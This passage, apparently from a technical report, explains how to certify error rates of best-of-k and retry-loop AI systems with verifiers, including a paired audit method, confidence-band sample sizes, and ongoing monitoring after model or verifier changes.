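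One study examined systems that generate k answers and release the highest-scoring one. It used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Plotting performance for every k from 1 to 64 takes 6,400 answers. Certifying every point to within 1/32, or about 3 percentage points, takes 192,000 answers with a standard method. The study's own method, the paired audit, needed 79,133 on average, which cost $1.91 to generate instead of $4.61.

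Most of the saving comes from leaving differences between questions out of the uncertainty. With k = 64, about three-quarters of the variation in whether the released answer is right comes from some questions being harder than others. If the goal is the average over a fixed list of questions, an audit that runs them all equally often only has to account for how much the outcome varies when the model answers the same question again. The paired audit measures this by running each question twice. If the chance of a right result on a question is p, the two results differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the share of questions with different results measures the remaining variation.

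Sarkar and Baichoo tested the audit on stored answers, for which they could calculate the true curve. None of its 3,255 bands missed any part of the curve. Bands from a bootstrap that resampled answers within each question missed part of it in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3%, slightly more than the intended 5%. The audit doesn't always need fewer answers than other methods. When a band twice as wide was enough, it used more than its best competitor on all 185 main stored sets.

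The results also show how much the choice of verifier matters. When a language model answered each of the 100 questions 64 times, at least one answer was right 96.0% of the time. The answer to which the model gave the highest average probability was right only 76.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for a single answer.

Sarkar and Baichoo didn't test retry loops, but one of their simpler methods carries over. For each request, record the attempt on which the loop released a wrong answer, if it did. That one number gives the outcome for every cap, and a standard inequality then puts a band around errors per request at all caps at once. With n requests drawn at random, the 95% band extends

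√(ln 40/(2n))

on either side of the estimate, where ln is the natural logarithm. A band of 3 percentage points takes about 2,050 requests. For the mixture with a cap of ten, that is about 4,100 attempts. A band of one point takes about 18,400 requests. If the team commits to a cap of five before looking at the data, about 2,700 are enough for the same precision.

A curve certified for a fixed list of questions isn't guaranteed to hold for other questions. To cover the population from which the list was drawn, Sarkar and Baichoo add an allowance to the band. With 64 values of k and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 20 percentage points for a random sample of 100 questions and about 6 for 1,000. The allowance is conservative. It shrinks as the number of questions grows, but generating more answers to the same questions doesn't reduce it.

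### After the model or verifier changes

A pilot covers one model, one verifier and one mix of requests. Iyengar used only the oldest of 175 systems as a pilot to predict how many SWE-bench issues the whole pool would solve. When the pilot was small, every forecasting method badly underestimated the result, because later systems were much stronger. Upgrading to a stronger model can also raise f, as it did on HumanEval, so the old value may make the new loop look safer than it is.

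The work the team has to repeat depends on what changed. If only the verifier is new, the team can run it on the stored attempts and label only the accepted answers that don't already have labels. If the model or prompt is new, the team needs new attempts and new labels. Reusing the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. If only the mix of requests has changed, reweighting the kinds of task may be enough.

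Some changes happen without notice, such as an update to a model that another company hosts. The program can track the acceptance rate, the number of attempts per request and the share of unresolved requests without labels. A sudden shift in these figures is a reason to investigate, but the error rate can rise even when they stay steady. For example, if the strong model's success rate falls from 80% to 77% and f rises from 10% to 21%, the verifier still accepts 78% of attempts, but the share of released answers that are wrong rises from 2.6% to 6.2%.

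To catch a change like that, the team has to keep labelling a random sample of released answers. In a sample of 300, it would expect about 8 errors before the change and 19 after it. An alarm set at 14 errors would detect the change about nine times in ten, and would go off in about one sample in 40 when the error rate hadn't changed.

If the team uses the errors it finds to improve the verifier, those examples no longer give a fair estimate of f, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found. The next estimate should come from requests the team did not use to improve the verifier.
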